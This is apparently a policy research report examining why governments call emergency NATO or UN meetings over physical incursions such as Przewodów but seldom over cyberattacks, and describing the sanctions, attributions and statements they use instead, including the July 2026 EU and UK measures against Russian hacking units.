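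**A known procedure** is the factor with the weakest support. NATO's ambassadors are permanently in Brussels, so the alliance can meet within hours of an Article 4 request, as it did over the drones. An ally hit by malware can use the same procedure but has no precedent for doing so. Poland invoked Article 4 over an airspace violation in September 2025, and Estonia did the same less than two weeks later, but no ally has ever invoked it over a cyberattack. A first cyber request would plausibly make a second one easier, though pressure from Rutte's office to keep requests rare works against that.

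Seven incidents are enough to support only some of these conclusions. One counter-example can show that a factor isn't necessary, so the conclusions about attribution, cost and deaths don't depend on having many cases. The four conditions are less certain because the incidents were chosen on the basis that meetings followed them. Estimating how often physical violations lead to meetings would also require counting those that governments handled routinely, such as stray drones and cut cables.

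Russia was also a suspect or the requesting government in six of the incidents, and all but Salisbury took place during or beside a war. Governments may have met over the jets and drones mainly because they feared that the war in Ukraine would spread. If so, the same drone crossing a peaceful border might lead only to a phone call.

The conditions are also hard to separate, since most physical attacks are visible immediately and most fit an established procedure. A cyberattack that caused deaths or visible destruction in a country at peace would be a much better test, but there is no public record of one. Physical acts seem to bring emergency meetings much more readily than digital ones, but the evidence does not yet show exactly which condition makes the difference.

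### Przewodów and the price of speed

On 15 November 2022, Russia fired about a hundred missiles at Ukraine. That afternoon, a missile struck a grain facility in Przewodów, Poland, a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. A news agency, citing a US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. Latvia's defence minister publicly blamed Russia. Volodymyr Zelensky called the strike an attack on collective security and said the allies had to act. The Polish government raised the readiness of some military units and considered invoking NATO's Article 4.

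Leaders of the G7 and several other NATO members, who were in Bali for a G20 summit, held an emergency meeting the next morning, before anyone had settled where the missile that hit Poland came from. Their joint statement condemned Russia's strikes on Ukraine and offered support for Poland's investigation, but it did not accuse Russia of firing the missile. President Joe Biden told reporters that the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely.

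NATO's ambassadors met in Brussels later that day. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said afterwards that a Ukrainian air defence missile had probably caused the explosion, and that there was no sign of a deliberate attack. He held Russia ultimately responsible, because Ukraine was defending itself against Russian missiles. Poland did not invoke Article 4. Zelensky insisted for a time that the missile was not Ukrainian, but Polish investigators reached the same conclusion as Stoltenberg.

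The first suspicion was therefore wrong, but the emergency meetings did little harm. They committed nobody to act, and they let leaders compare intelligence before making accusations. The meetings probably calmed the situation, though nobody can prove it. The greatest danger came from what individual officials and journalists said beforehand. The mistake would have done far more harm if the allies had been deciding whether to invoke Article 5, so the conditional wording of 2001 was prudent.

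Poland suffered less from a mistake of this kind in September 2025. Its deputy foreign minister showed the Security Council a photograph of a house in Wyryki as evidence of damage by Russian drones. It later emerged that a missile fired at a drone by a Polish F-16 had probably hit the house. The drones had still violated Polish airspace, but the mistake made it easy for critics to attack the government.

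In November 2026, Polish officials at first reported two missiles and a suspected drone, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). Two days later, prosecutors identified the third object as a missile. The allies met the next day, and the three-day wait let Poland correct its account before it presented the case.

Corrections came quickly in these cases because soldiers had radar tracks and investigators had wreckage. Early suspicions about a cyberattack could go uncorrected for much longer, because formal attribution has usually taken months. A meeting within two weeks of an attack could still collect facts and arrange help, but ministers who named a culprit would risk being wrong, as Estonia's foreign minister did in 2007.

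## Why do governments hit by cyberattacks rarely ask for a meeting?

A government that suffers a cyberattack can usually get its allies or the Security Council to discuss it within days, but it rarely asks them to. The evidence suggests this is mainly because most cyberattacks do not anger voters enough for them to demand a dramatic response, and because ministers doubt that a meeting would produce anything worth announcing. In some cases, governments also hold back because of secrecy, fear of escalation or a reluctance to condemn what their own spies do.

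Most of this evidence is indirect because few leaders have said publicly why they did not ask for a meeting. Edi Rama's remarks about Albania and Article 5 are an exception. Researchers have instead counted past attacks, run war games and surveyed voters, mostly to study retaliation rather than diplomacy.

### Secrecy

Accusing a state of a cyberattack can reveal how the victim identified it. Gambrill and Schroeder's *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (2022) is a written exchange among specialists for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. In it, Kurt Sanger, a former lawyer at US Cyber Command, explains that the accused state can demand the victim's evidence. The victim must then either reveal information that could expose its sources or spoil later operations, or leave the accusation unsupported.

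Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, describe the same difficulty with nuclear intelligence. Governments often want to expose another state's violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international body can help if it keeps the intelligence secret. The Security Council is badly suited to this because Russia and China are members and would see any evidence presented against them.

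Governments that have been attacked also want to hide their weaknesses. Jüri Luik, then Estonia's defence minister, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in 2018 that governments are cautious about describing attacks even to allies, because doing so usually reveals where they are vulnerable.

Sometimes the attacker and the victim both prefer silence. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson argues that rival powers often keep each other's secrets to stop a limited conflict from growing. Winter-Levy's review of the book, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), gives an example from the Korean War. US intelligence reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and were piloting more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions, but neither Washington nor Moscow admitted it. Publicity could have strengthened hawks at home, who might have pushed their leaders into a wider war. Shulsky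 (2019), in another review, adds that it could also have stirred up hawks on the other side.

Carson's argument implies that acknowledging a hostile act has consequences even when everyone already knows about it, and an emergency meeting acknowledges the act very publicly.

According to War on the Rocks' *Could Obama Have Stopped the Election Hack?*, US officials disagreed about how to respond to Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Some wanted to expose and punish Russia publicly. Others doubted that this would deter Moscow and feared it would support Donald Trump's claims of a rigged election. Obama also approved a covert cyber operation. Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, suggests that the operation let him threaten Russia without a public spectacle, since the Russians could detect it and others could not.

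Carson's theory fits hacking less well than Soviet pilots. Winter-Levy points out that Carson says little about cyberspace and that outsiders now expose covert action much more often. Private security companies discovered many of the largest hacks, so governments could not have kept them quiet. In the same Atlantic Council exchange, Justin Key Canfil argues that victims have become more willing to accuse attackers publicly.

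A need for secrecy should also lead governments to ask for closed meetings rather than none. NATO's ambassadors talk in private, and Luik said the alliance had found a sound way to exchange such information confidentially. Georgia's supporters used a closed session at the UN. Albania was clearly not keeping quiet when it broke off relations with Iran, yet it did not ask for an emergency meeting either.

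### Reciprocity and the SolarWinds campaign

A government that hacks others has trouble condemning a hack against itself. In 2015, after hackers copied the personnel files of millions of American government workers, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." He added that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

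The SolarWinds campaign is the best case for studying this reluctance. In early 2020, hackers slipped malware into updates for Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds that large organisations use to manage their networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update. The hackers then spied on a small share of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye found the malware while investigating a theft from its own network, and the campaign became public on 13 December 2020.

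Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said five days later that the Russians were "pretty clearly" responsible, although Trump then suggested it might have been China. On 5 January 2021, US agencies said the campaign was likely Russian and described it as intelligence gathering. The Biden administration formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, on 15 April, 123 days after the campaign became public. It also imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. NATO and the EU issued statements of solidarity the same day, which puts the case at step three of the response ladder. Russia denied involvement.

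The United States does not appear to have asked for an emergency meeting at the UN or NATO, though it could have done so at either. Some American politicians used much stronger language than their government. Senator Dick Durbin called the hack "virtually a declaration of war". Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, replied to such reactions that the United States had no principled basis to complain, because it also hacks foreign government networks on a huge scale.

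In April the White House was careful to object to the campaign's breadth and its costs to private companies rather than to espionage itself. An emergency meeting would have made that distinction hard to maintain, because Russia could have used its speaking time to discuss American spying.

A government that complains about spying can have its own spying exposed. After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the Soviet Union complained to the Security Council, which met about three weeks after the incident. The US ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, responded by displaying a carved wooden Great Seal that Soviet schoolchildren had given to the American ambassador in Moscow, with a listening device inside. Only Poland voted with the Soviet Union for its draft resolution.

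The U-2 case shows that a government that spies can still complain about being spied on if it sees an advantage. The Soviet Union also had wreckage and a captured pilot to show, which victims of hacking lack.

Reciprocity explains little outside espionage. WannaCry and NotPetya locked or destroyed data, which governments do to one another much less often than they spy. Costa Rica and Albania also have no known history of hacking other countries that an attacker could have cited if they complained.

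### Restraint

Governments may avoid emergency meetings because they want to keep a cyberattack from turning into a larger confrontation. When Biden announced the sanctions over SolarWinds, he said the United States was not looking to "kick off a cycle of escalation and conflict with Russia", and that he could have gone further but had chosen to be proportionate.

Research on past cyberattacks shows that governments usually hold back. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 of them, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. The count covers only operations that became public, and it measures retaliation by hacking, so it doesn't directly show how often governments asked for meetings.

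Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan tried to explain this restraint in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). According to a summary by Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, they argue that four features of the technology make cyber operations poor tools for escalating conflicts.

- A government may have no suitable capability ready when it wants to hit back, since hackers need time to break into each target.
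- The effects are uncertain and often small.
- Using a capability can reveal it to the enemy, which makes governments hesitate.
- Cyberattacks usually do too little harm to make a military response seem worthwhile.

Michael Fischerkeller, Richard Harknett and Emily Goldman see the fact that cyber operations have rarely led to war as evidence of a settled pattern of competition. In an essay for Lawfare, Fischerkeller and Harknett describe a tacit agreement among states to pursue their interests without going to war. In an earlier paper, *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018), they criticise scholars for concentrating on rare, destructive attacks. If governments see hacking as everyday competition, they have little reason to treat any one hack as an emergency.

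Researchers disagree about what would happen in a crisis between armed rivals. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders a way to avoid using military force. Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* reports that in 277 war games, teams of security officials, business people and students were reluctant to escalate with cyber operations and preferred to match what the other side had done. The Monkey Cage (2018) reports surveys of 800 people in which authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures 35 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for democracies.

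In the Atlantic Council exchange, Fischerkeller accepts the evidence for everyday competition but says there is none for crises, when leaders have little time and fear war. He thinks cyber operations could then cause unintended escalation. Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, replies that cyber operations could calm a crisis, because they lack physical violence and their ambiguity gives leaders time. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that hacking can release pressure in calm periods but may increase it when tensions are already high.

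The war games cannot settle this question, because players know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Fischerkeller's warning about crises is plausible, but it rests on theory because there have been so few cases.

Fischerkeller's view suggests why the allies reacted so mildly to NotPetya. He argues that when there is no crisis, governments may be inclined to treat damage that spills over from another country's conflict as a costly accident. The CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, concluded that a state was probably behind NotPetya but called for an international investigation instead of blaming Russia. Fischerkeller expects allies would be more inclined to invoke Article 5 if the same attack came during a crisis. The Viasat attack came on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and the allies still did not invoke Article 5 over it, though its effects in their own countries were limited.

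Restraint better explains why governments do not bomb the hackers than why they do not ask for a meeting. An emergency meeting commits no one to retaliate, as the meetings over Przewodów showed. Poland and Estonia asked for meetings about Russian drones and jets even though those incidents carried a more obvious risk of a direct clash with a nuclear power than Albania's dispute with Iran did.

### Public pressure

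When a cyberattack angers voters, they push leaders to act. Without that pressure, a leader can leave the matter to specialists. According to War on the Rocks, the secrecy of cyber operations also lets politicians hide the consequences for a while and avoid demands to respond. Several experiments have tested how angry cyberattacks make people.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider examined whether people judge an attack by its effects or by the means the attacker used. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes a design with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means and caused economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. The researchers compared support for retaliatory air strikes across the versions. If only effects mattered, people would want the same response to a cyberattack and a bomb that did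 equal harm.

A 2019 study by Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for an air strike with similar effects, according to Schneider's summary in Good Authority's *Are cyber-operations a U.S. retaliatory option for the Saudi oil field strikes?*. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, reports that the researchers surveyed about 1,000 people, and that many would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as a conventional attack.

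Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, tested whether deaths change this. In October 2018 they surveyed 1,848 people: 607 in the United States, 597 in the United Kingdom and 644 in Israel. Most participants watched one of four realistic television news reports about an attack on a railway, while a control group saw none. In the lethal version, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal version, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Two of the reports blamed a cyberattack and two blamed a conventional attack. Participants then rated their support for missile and cyber strikes on a scale from one to six.

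Lethal cyberattacks produced as much support for retaliation as lethal conventional attacks. Support was lowest after the non-lethal cyberattack, about 0.4 points below that after the lethal conventional attack. Anger, not anxiety or a sense of threat, explained a substantial part of the increase in support among people who saw an attack.

The control group supported retaliation about as strongly as people who had seen a report of a deadly attack. A follow-up with 737 people found that those who had seen no report imagined an attack with many casualties. Voters may support retaliation for cyberattacks in the abstract but react mildly to a real one that stops hospital bookings.

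The overall result came mainly from the British and Israeli participants. The American sample showed no difference between the kinds of attack, which seems to conflict with Kreps and Schneider's findings, also from Americans. But the studies used different questions. Shandler and colleagues described terrorism by an unidentified attacker and combined missile and cyber strikes into one score, while Schneider's design measured support for air strikes.

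Researchers also disagree about whether deaths create a threshold. Shandler and colleagues describe one, but a study by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, quoted in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), found "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. Support for harsher retaliation rose gradually with severity. Shandler and colleagues tested only two levels of harm, theft and seven deaths, so their experiment cannot distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. *Responding to Uncertainty*, an article by researchers at Stanford University, says it is still unclear why people react less strongly to cyberattacks. It also cites evidence that people prefer restraint after election interference, which may help explain why disinformation has not led to emergency meetings either.

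Cyberattacks have rarely caused deaths that the public could clearly trace to the hackers. In 2020, a patient died after a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced an ambulance to take her elsewhere, but German prosecutors later concluded they could not prove the delay had killed her.

The surveys measure support for retaliation, and a government whose voters don't want air strikes might find a meeting attractive. The surveys alone also can't explain why Estonia sought a meeting over three jets that harmed nobody. Kreps and Schneider's result helps explain this, because it suggests that people react to the means of attack as well as the damage. A foreign warplane may alarm people in a way that stolen or locked data does not.

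### The cost of an empty meeting

A government that asks its allies for help and gets none is worse off than one that never asked. Before the request, the attacker has to guess how the allies would react. If they meet and do nothing, the attacker learns that an attack of this size is fairly safe. The victim's voters learn this too, and NATO loses part of the benefit of keeping its threshold for collective defence vague.

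The danger is greatest when a government asks to invoke Article 5. In the Atlantic Council exchange, Katherine Hasty calls a request that fails to win unanimous support arguably one of the worst possible outcomes. She worries that a weak response could encourage more Russian attacks and show China where the allies disagree. Lonergan adds that public disagreement could damage NATO's credibility well beyond cyberspace.

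Officials have described similar concerns. Recalling the argument over Viasat, former US cyber ambassador Nathaniel Fick said in The Record that NATO's "bedrock" is that it speaks with one voice. James Lewis told The Hill that governments want discretion over when they go to war, and a formal request takes some of that away. In Scientific American's *How the U.S. Could Retaliate against Russia's Information War*, he said that Russia had dismissed an earlier warning from Obama as an empty threat, so Obama had to follow through on the next one.

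The risk of a public failure could discourage a victim from asking its allies for help. Suppose useful action by the allies would be worth 10 units to the victim, and a public failure would do it 30 units of harm. Asking then makes sense only if the chance of action is above 75 percent. If failure would do only 5 units of harm, a chance of just over one in three is enough. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a government might ask for talks and still avoid invoking Article 5, where failure would do much more harm.

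This argument is weaker for Article 4 consultations and the Security Council, where expectations are low. Poland, for example, does not seem to have lost anything by going to the Council in September 2025.

Allies mostly respond to a cyberattack by sending specialists, sharing technical data and imposing sanctions, none of which requires a meeting. A government has little reason to ask for a meeting if it expects only a promise of technical help it is already receiving. Physical incidents allow a more visible response. After the drones crossed into Poland, NATO could send aircraft, which voters could see and Russia had to take into account.

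### Which explanations account for most of the record?

The table ranks the explanations by how many of the known cases each one fits. The ranking is a judgement, since most governments have not given their reasons.

| Rank | Explanation | Fits well | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak public pressure | WannaCry, NotPetya, Viasat, SolarWinds | Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency |
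| 2 | Little to gain from a meeting, and a cost if it fails | Albania, Viasat, Costa Rica | Estonia in 2007, whose ministers publicly sought a strong allied response |
| 3 | Restraint | Albania, Viasat, SolarWinds | Costa Rica, where criminals carried out the attacks |
| 4 | Secrecy | The US election in 2016, the closed discussion of Georgia | Albania and Estonia, which accused other states openly |
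| 5 | Reciprocity | SolarWinds and other espionage | Destructive attacks, and victims with no known hacking record |

Weak public pressure ranks first among the explanations because it applies to attacks by states and criminals, on large and small countries, and because experiments support it. The second explanation fits almost as many cases but has less evidence, mostly remarks by officials and specialists. Secrecy probably affects when governments accuse an attacker more than whether they ask for a meeting. Reciprocity may well be the strongest reason in espionage cases, but it explains few others.

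Several of these explanations are hard to tell apart. Weak public pressure and restraint both predict a mild response some months after the attack. Carson's theory combines secrecy with restraint, since leaders keep quiet partly to avoid escalation. SolarWinds fits three of the five explanations, and Biden's stated wish to avoid escalation does not rule out the others.

Records of private discussions would help explain why governments rarely ask for a meeting, but they may stay secret for decades, as with the Soviet pilots in Korea. A cyberattack that clearly killed people would be a more immediate test. If public pressure is the main reason governments ask for emergency meetings, the victim's government should ask for one within days. If it did not, secrecy or fear of escalation would look much more important than they do now.

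## What do governments do about cyberattacks instead?

After a serious cyberattack, technicians usually contain the damage and security agencies share what they find. Months later, several governments may jointly name the attacker, summon its ambassador, impose sanctions or bring criminal charges. This routine has helped keep cyberattacks from turning into diplomatic crises, but there is little evidence that it makes attackers stop.

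### From containment to indictment

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked 30 wind and solar sites in Poland, a manufacturing company and a heating plant that serves almost half a million customers. There was no blackout. *Raport z incydentu w sektorze energii 29.12*, by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, concluded that the attackers' only aim was destruction and compared the attacks to arson. The hackers also attacked a smaller plant that heats homes for 50,000 people. Analysts needed more than three months to work out what had happened there, according to CERT Polska's *Uzupełnienie raportu z incydentu w sektorze energii 29 grudnia 2025*.

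The response went through most of the usual steps.

| Step | What happened | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Two national response teams and a joint operations centre handle the attack | From 0 |
| Accusation by the victim | Prime Minister Donald Tusk blames groups linked to Russian intelligence | 17 |
| Sharing of technical findings | CERT Polska publishes its report | 32 |
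| Joint attribution and sanctions | The EU and the United Kingdom blame a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) and announce sanctions | 196 |
| Summons | Germany, Finland and France call in Russian diplomats | 196 to 200 |
| Indictment | No public charges | – |

*Containment* means cutting off infected machines, removing the intruders and restoring systems from backups. Agencies then share what they have learned so that others can look for the same intruders in their own networks. CERT Polska, for example, published rules for detecting the attackers' tools. Agencies share most information privately with each other, and some at regular events such as the annual cyber defence conference that NATO (2026) held with industry leaders in November.

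In a *joint attribution*, several governments blame the same attacker, usually on the same day. Joint attributions take time partly because early suspicions differ. In January 2026, the security company ESET linked the malware used in Poland to Sandworm, a hacking unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. CERT Polska's evidence pointed to hackers whom others associate with the FSB, and the EU and the United Kingdom blamed the FSB in July.

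Governments often summon an ambassador to the foreign ministry to hear a formal protest, because doing so is quick and easy. In December 2025, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference (Associated Press, *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference*, 2025). It also announced that it and its EU partners would monitor Russian diplomats' travel between countries in Europe's passport-free area (Ukrinform, *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat*).

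Criminal charges are mainly an American practice. In March 2022, the US Justice Department published charges against three officers of the FSB's Centre 16 over years of hacking into energy companies. The EU later blamed the same unit for the attack on Poland. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so such defendants hardly ever face trial, but an indictment still puts detailed evidence on the public record and makes foreign travel risky for the people it names.

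### The July 2026 campaign

On 13 July 2026, the EU accused Centre 16 of controlling several hacker groups, including Turla. It named nine countries as targets: France, Germany, Poland, Cyprus, the Netherlands, Austria, Slovakia, Romania and Finland. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said there were at least ten, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep*, a Norwegian news report.

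This campaign, as governments called it, was a collection of operations over about 15 years. Centre 16 had been spying on French government bodies since 2010, according to the *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) describes some of the operations. The hackers targeted email accounts at the armed forces ministry from 2017 and the network of the French embassy in Moscow in 2018. In 2019, investigators detected a breach of a server in the judicial sector. In February 2025, hackers took a large amount of data from a research institute that works for the defence industry.

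The attacks on Poland were the most aggressive because they were sabotage. According to the French ministry, they targeted water treatment as well as energy. In the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, ministers said that the December attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. But Olszewski (2026), a secretary of state in Poland's digital ministry, told parliament that a fully successful attack would have affected power and heat for only a limited number of customers in a limited area. The British figure may come from the number of customers who get their heat from the larger plant, which is close to 500,000.

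The same week, the Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador over another operation. Hackers had broken into private security cameras near routes that carry military supplies to Ukraine, according to Romanchenko's *The Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador over the hacking of CCTV cameras*. France's protest was milder than Barrot had announced. He had promised to summon the ambassador, but on 17 July a department director received the embassy's chargé d'affaires, the diplomat standing in for the ambassador (French Foreign Ministry, *Summoning of the chargé d'affaires of the Russian Federation's embassy in France* (2026)).

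The EU announced sanctions on nine people and four organisations. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026), the legal act for cyber sanctions, lists the four organisations but only eight of the people, so the EU may have listed the ninth under another set of rules. The eight are:

- two officers of GRU Unit 29155, which has carried out both sabotage and hacking
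- two hackers from Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a group that the EU links to the GRU
- the developer and the seller of Lumma, a program that steals passwords
- a senior figure in the Trickbot and Conti ransomware operations
- the owner of Media Land, a company that rents servers to criminals and resists attempts to shut them down.

The United Kingdom sanctioned 24 people and organisations, several of which are also on the EU's list. The 24 include three senior GRU officers and ten people connected with Rybar, a media company that the British government accuses of spreading false stories about Ukraine.

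The two governments blamed the FSB for the attack on Poland, but neither described anyone on these lists as an FSB officer. They sanctioned officers of another Russian service, along with criminals, so the July sanctions did not fall on the people accused of attacking Poland's heating plants. EU law partly explains the mismatch, because it treats sanctions on a person as separate from blaming a state.

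### Why NATO issued a statement

NATO's response followed the EU and British announcements the same day, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026). In NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), the Council condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" and called them a threat to allied security. The full text, reproduced in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, notes the British and EU statements and sanctions but does not name the FSB or mention Article 4. It adds that the allies may respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing".

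This was firmer than the Council's words on Albania in 2022, when the allies only acknowledged that others had blamed Iran. But the Council had made almost the same condemnation a year earlier, at the start of NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025). In May 2025 it had also expressed solidarity with the Czech Republic, which blamed China for hacking its foreign ministry (NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025)).

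No official appears to have explained why Poland did not ask for Article 4 consultations over the December attack. The closest evidence is Olszewski's written answer to a member of parliament. He said Poland had not asked the EU or NATO for support, and that it cooperated continuously with allied ministries, response teams and intelligence services. Poland could apparently get the help it needed without a special request.

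Polish leaders' description of the attack would also have made a request awkward. Tusk said on 15 January that "at no point was critical infrastructure threatened", according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). He presented the episode as a successful defence, which would have been hard to reconcile with telling allies that Poland felt threatened.

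By July there was even less reason to consult urgently. The attack was more than six months old, and much of the campaign was espionage, which many allies also practise. The main new measure was sanctions, which the EU and national governments impose and NATO does not. NATO can also agree a statement without a meeting, by circulating a draft that takes effect unless an ally objects before a deadline. Poland welcomed the EU and NATO statements in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026).

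The failure of the attack on the energy system does not by itself explain the choice, since the same government had invoked Article 4 over the drones less than four months earlier. If saboteurs had set real fires at thirty energy sites, it would probably have invoked Article 4 again.

The EU issued its accusation from a scheduled meeting of foreign ministers, so the July response reached step four of the response ladder.

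### The EU's toolbox and its sanctions

In 2017, EU governments agreed on a *cyber diplomacy toolbox*, a set of joint responses to hostile cyber activity. It includes cooperation and dialogue with other countries, public statements, sanctions, and support for a member that takes its own lawful countermeasures. The EU can use these tools separately or together, and it does not have to respond to any particular attack.

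A May 2019 law lets the EU sanction people and organisations for a cyberattack that comes from outside the Union and has a "significant effect". Officials judge this by factors such as the number of people and countries affected, the money lost and the sensitivity of stolen data. A failed attack also counts if its potential effect was significant. Every member government must agree to each sanction. The EU then freezes the target's assets and forbids EU citizens and companies to give the target money. It also bans sanctioned individuals from entering the EU.

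The EU had sanctioned 17 people and four organisations over cyberattacks by January 2025, according to EUbusiness. Two further rounds brought the total to 27 people and 11 organisations.

| Date | People added | Organisations added | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6 | 3 | WannaCry, NotPetya and other attacks |
| October 2020 | 2 | 1 | The 2015 hack of the German parliament |
| June 2024 | 6 | 0 | Russian state hackers and ransomware criminals |
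| January 2025 | 3 | 0 | Attacks on Estonian ministries in 2020 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 3 | Attacks on member states, some linked to a Chinese company |
| July 2026 | 8 | 4 | Russian officers, hackers and criminal services |

The Chinese company is Integrity Technology Group, which the EU says helped hackers known as Flax Typhoon (Agence Europe's *EU adopts sanctions against two individuals and three entities responsible for cyber-attacks*, 2026). The current listings run until 18 May 2027 and the legal framework until a year later (Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*). Eight non-EU countries, including Albania, have promised to follow the renewed sanctions (The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions*, 2026).

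The EU can also list hackers under a separate set of sanctions for Russia's "destabilising activities", created in October 2024. When the EEAS published *Russian hybrid threats*, that list had 65 people and 17 organisations. Even together, these lists are small compared with the more than 3,400 targets that the United Kingdom alone has sanctioned over the war in Ukraine.

### The UN's standing process

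The UN's work on cyber threats mostly concerns rules and communication. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary *norms* of responsible behaviour, and the General Assembly urged all states to follow them. The norms include not intentionally damaging another state's critical infrastructure, not knowingly letting attackers use one's territory, and answering requests for help from a country under attack.

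The directory of national contact points, which Russia recommended to Lebanon in 2024, opened in May of that year. Governments nominate a diplomat and a technical specialist whom other states can contact during an incident. This could help officials check whether an attack came from the country it seems to come from. The check depends on an honest answer, so it is likely to work better for attacks by criminals than for attacks ordered by the state being asked.

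The Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that first met in March 2026, replaced a series of temporary groups. All UN members can take part in its discussions of threats, norms, international law, ways of building trust, and help for countries with weak defences. It works by consensus and cannot investigate an attack or rule on who was responsible.

In July 2026, accusers including the EU and NATO appealed to the norms as a shared standard, and France pointed out that Russia had endorsed the rules it was breaking. France called this conduct "unworthy of a permanent member" of the Security Council, but there is no sign that it asked the Council to meet.

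### Does the routine change attackers' behaviour?

Governments have good reason to handle cyberattacks routinely because there are so many of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents involving critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that about 75 percent were linked to hostile states, according to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* (2026). That is about three state-linked incidents a week in one country. Ambassadors could not hold an emergency meeting about each, and most would not warrant one.

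The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, also argues that the measures change the attackers' calculations. Its *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) said that the July sanctions were "significantly raising the costs" for Russia and that they were the first cyber sanctions the EU and the United Kingdom had adopted in parallel. Coordination makes it harder to move money between jurisdictions, and the targets may lose customers who do not want to deal with a sanctioned company.

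Critics think the routine has made serious attacks normal and left attackers facing few consequences. Paganini (2026), in *EU Targets FSB-Linked Hackers in New Sanctions Over Cyber Sabotage*, noted how long the EU had taken to act on activity going back to 2010 and doubted that even European officials expected the sanctions to deter anyone. Germany's response to a physical plot supports the critics. After the attempted attack at Leipzig airport, Germany closed the Russian consulate general in Bonn, ended the lease on a Russian cultural centre in Berlin and tightened immigration controls on Russians (German Federal Foreign Office, *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference*, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, it had answered the cyber campaign with a summons and support for sanctions. Neither the Leipzig plot nor the attack on Poland's energy system had achieved its aim.

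Sanctions and criminal charges have a discouraging record. The EU sanctioned the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, better known as Sandworm, in July 2020. In a July 2026 regulation, the EU said that the centre "remains active in carrying out cyber-attacks" against the EU and its members. American charges against Centre 16 officers in 2022 did not stop the unit from attacking Poland, if the EU's attribution is right. In January 2025, the EU sanctioned three GRU officers who had attacked Estonia more than four years earlier, so any warning to their colleagues came late.

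Criminals have been resilient too. In May 2025, Microsoft and US authorities seized about 2,300 web addresses that Lumma used, but Britain's National Crime Agency counted at least 2,100 British victims in the six months before the July 2026 sanctions.

Overall attack counts have risen as well, though they are weaker evidence because they include many trivial attempts and depend on how well a country detects attacks. Poland recorded 270,000 cyberattacks in 2025, two and a half times as many as the year before, according to WSB-TV's *Poland faced a surge in cyberattacks in 2025* (2026). France says that Russia has continuously intensified its activity. The measures may still have had some effect, because Russia has had stronger reasons to attack Ukraine's supporters since 2022 and might have done more without the measures.

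The best evidence that pressure can work comes from China. In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing American companies' secrets. In 2015, it prepared sanctions shortly before a visit by President Xi Jinping. During the visit, he and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that network break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than five.

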